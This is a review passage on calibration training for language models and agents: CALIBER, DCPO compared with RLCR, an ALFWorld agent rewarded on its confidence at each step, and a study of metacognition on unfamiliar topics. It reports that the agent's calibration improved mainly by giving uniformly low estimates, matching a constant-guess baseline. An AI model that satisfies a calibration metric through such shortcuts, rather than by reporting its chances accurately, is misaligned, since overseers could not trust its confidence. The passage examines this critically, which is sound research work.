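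*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its chances of success both before and after reasoning. Its 7-billion-parameter model had a lower ECE than the strongest single-estimate method on all four tests, but had the best or equal-best AUROC on only two.

DCPO, from Ma and colleagues, addresses a conflict they see between raising an overconfident model's accuracy and lowering its confidence. It rewards the tokens of the solution for correctness and separately rewards the tokens of the confidence figure for how accurate the figure is. The second reward uses both the response's result and the success rate of the group of responses, which is a less noisy guide to the model's chances than a single result.

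In their tests on five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO cut Qwen3-8B's average ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. It matched the accuracy of plain correctness training and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. But Wang and colleagues didn't find an accuracy advantage over RLCR. In their comparison, accuracy on mathematics was 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO, and 64.2% with plain correctness training. Separating the rewards may help in some training setups, but RLCR can work without separate rewards.

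### Training an agent on its own results

These experiments all based the reward on confidence in an answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* instead bases it on how closely an agent's confidence at each step matches whether it eventually completes the task. The agent practised household chores in ALFWorld with four versions of a Brier-based reward.

Across all steps, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mostly because the agents learned to give low estimates. Failed attempts ran about four times as long as successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts. An agent that always estimated 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

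The agent also ranked its chances of success more accurately. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. In the most confident tenth of these steps, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still completed about as many chores as before.

But the agent had mainly learned which chores it was likely to fail. When successful and failed attempts were compared only within the same chore, early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement. The trained estimates could therefore help decide which chores to hand over at the start, but not when to abandon an attempt that is going badly. In a second simulation, TextWorld, the agent became better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task in the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over the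 full run.

### Why training may miss consistent errors

A trained estimate may depend on different information when the task is unfamiliar. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports training ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. The test questions came from topics left out of training. Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73, although the trained estimates came from a small added output unit instead of written numbers.

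The researchers compared these predictions with the accuracy and consistency of each model's answers. They measured accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option, and consistency as how concentrated its probabilities were, regardless of which option was most probable.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong, but a prediction based on consistency would be equally high in both cases.

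After training on arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on nearby arithmetic questions correlated more strongly with its accuracy (0.99) than with its consistency (0.84). After training on medicine, its predictions on medical topics it hadn't seen correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, which is what random guessing would score, even on the many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option.

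Distance from the training questions explained much of this difference. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but on science or medicine questions their predictions tracked how consistent their answers were. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its record on familiar topics much as an outside observer would. On an unfamiliar topic it has no such record and may be unable to distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one.

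Sampling more answers wouldn't expose most of these errors either, since tuned models tend to repeat their confident mistakes, as Huang and colleagues found.

The experiment used small models that answered without reasoning, so its results may not apply to agents. But an agent can also be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose it has learned to predict how often it will succeed at fixing Python code, and then moves to a system that stores dates in an unusual way. If it always assumes the usual format, it will make the same mistake in every attempt, and a prediction based on how consistent its attempts are will stay high.

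A developer would need results from the new kind of task to correct the estimates. If the agent succeeds about 35% of the time, 50 graded attempts would measure its success rate to within about 13 percentage points. That is enough to reveal a 40-point bias, but not to show which of the next repairs will fail. To catch the mistaken date rule, the developer would need a check that doesn't rely on the agent's assumption, such as a test written by someone who knows the system.
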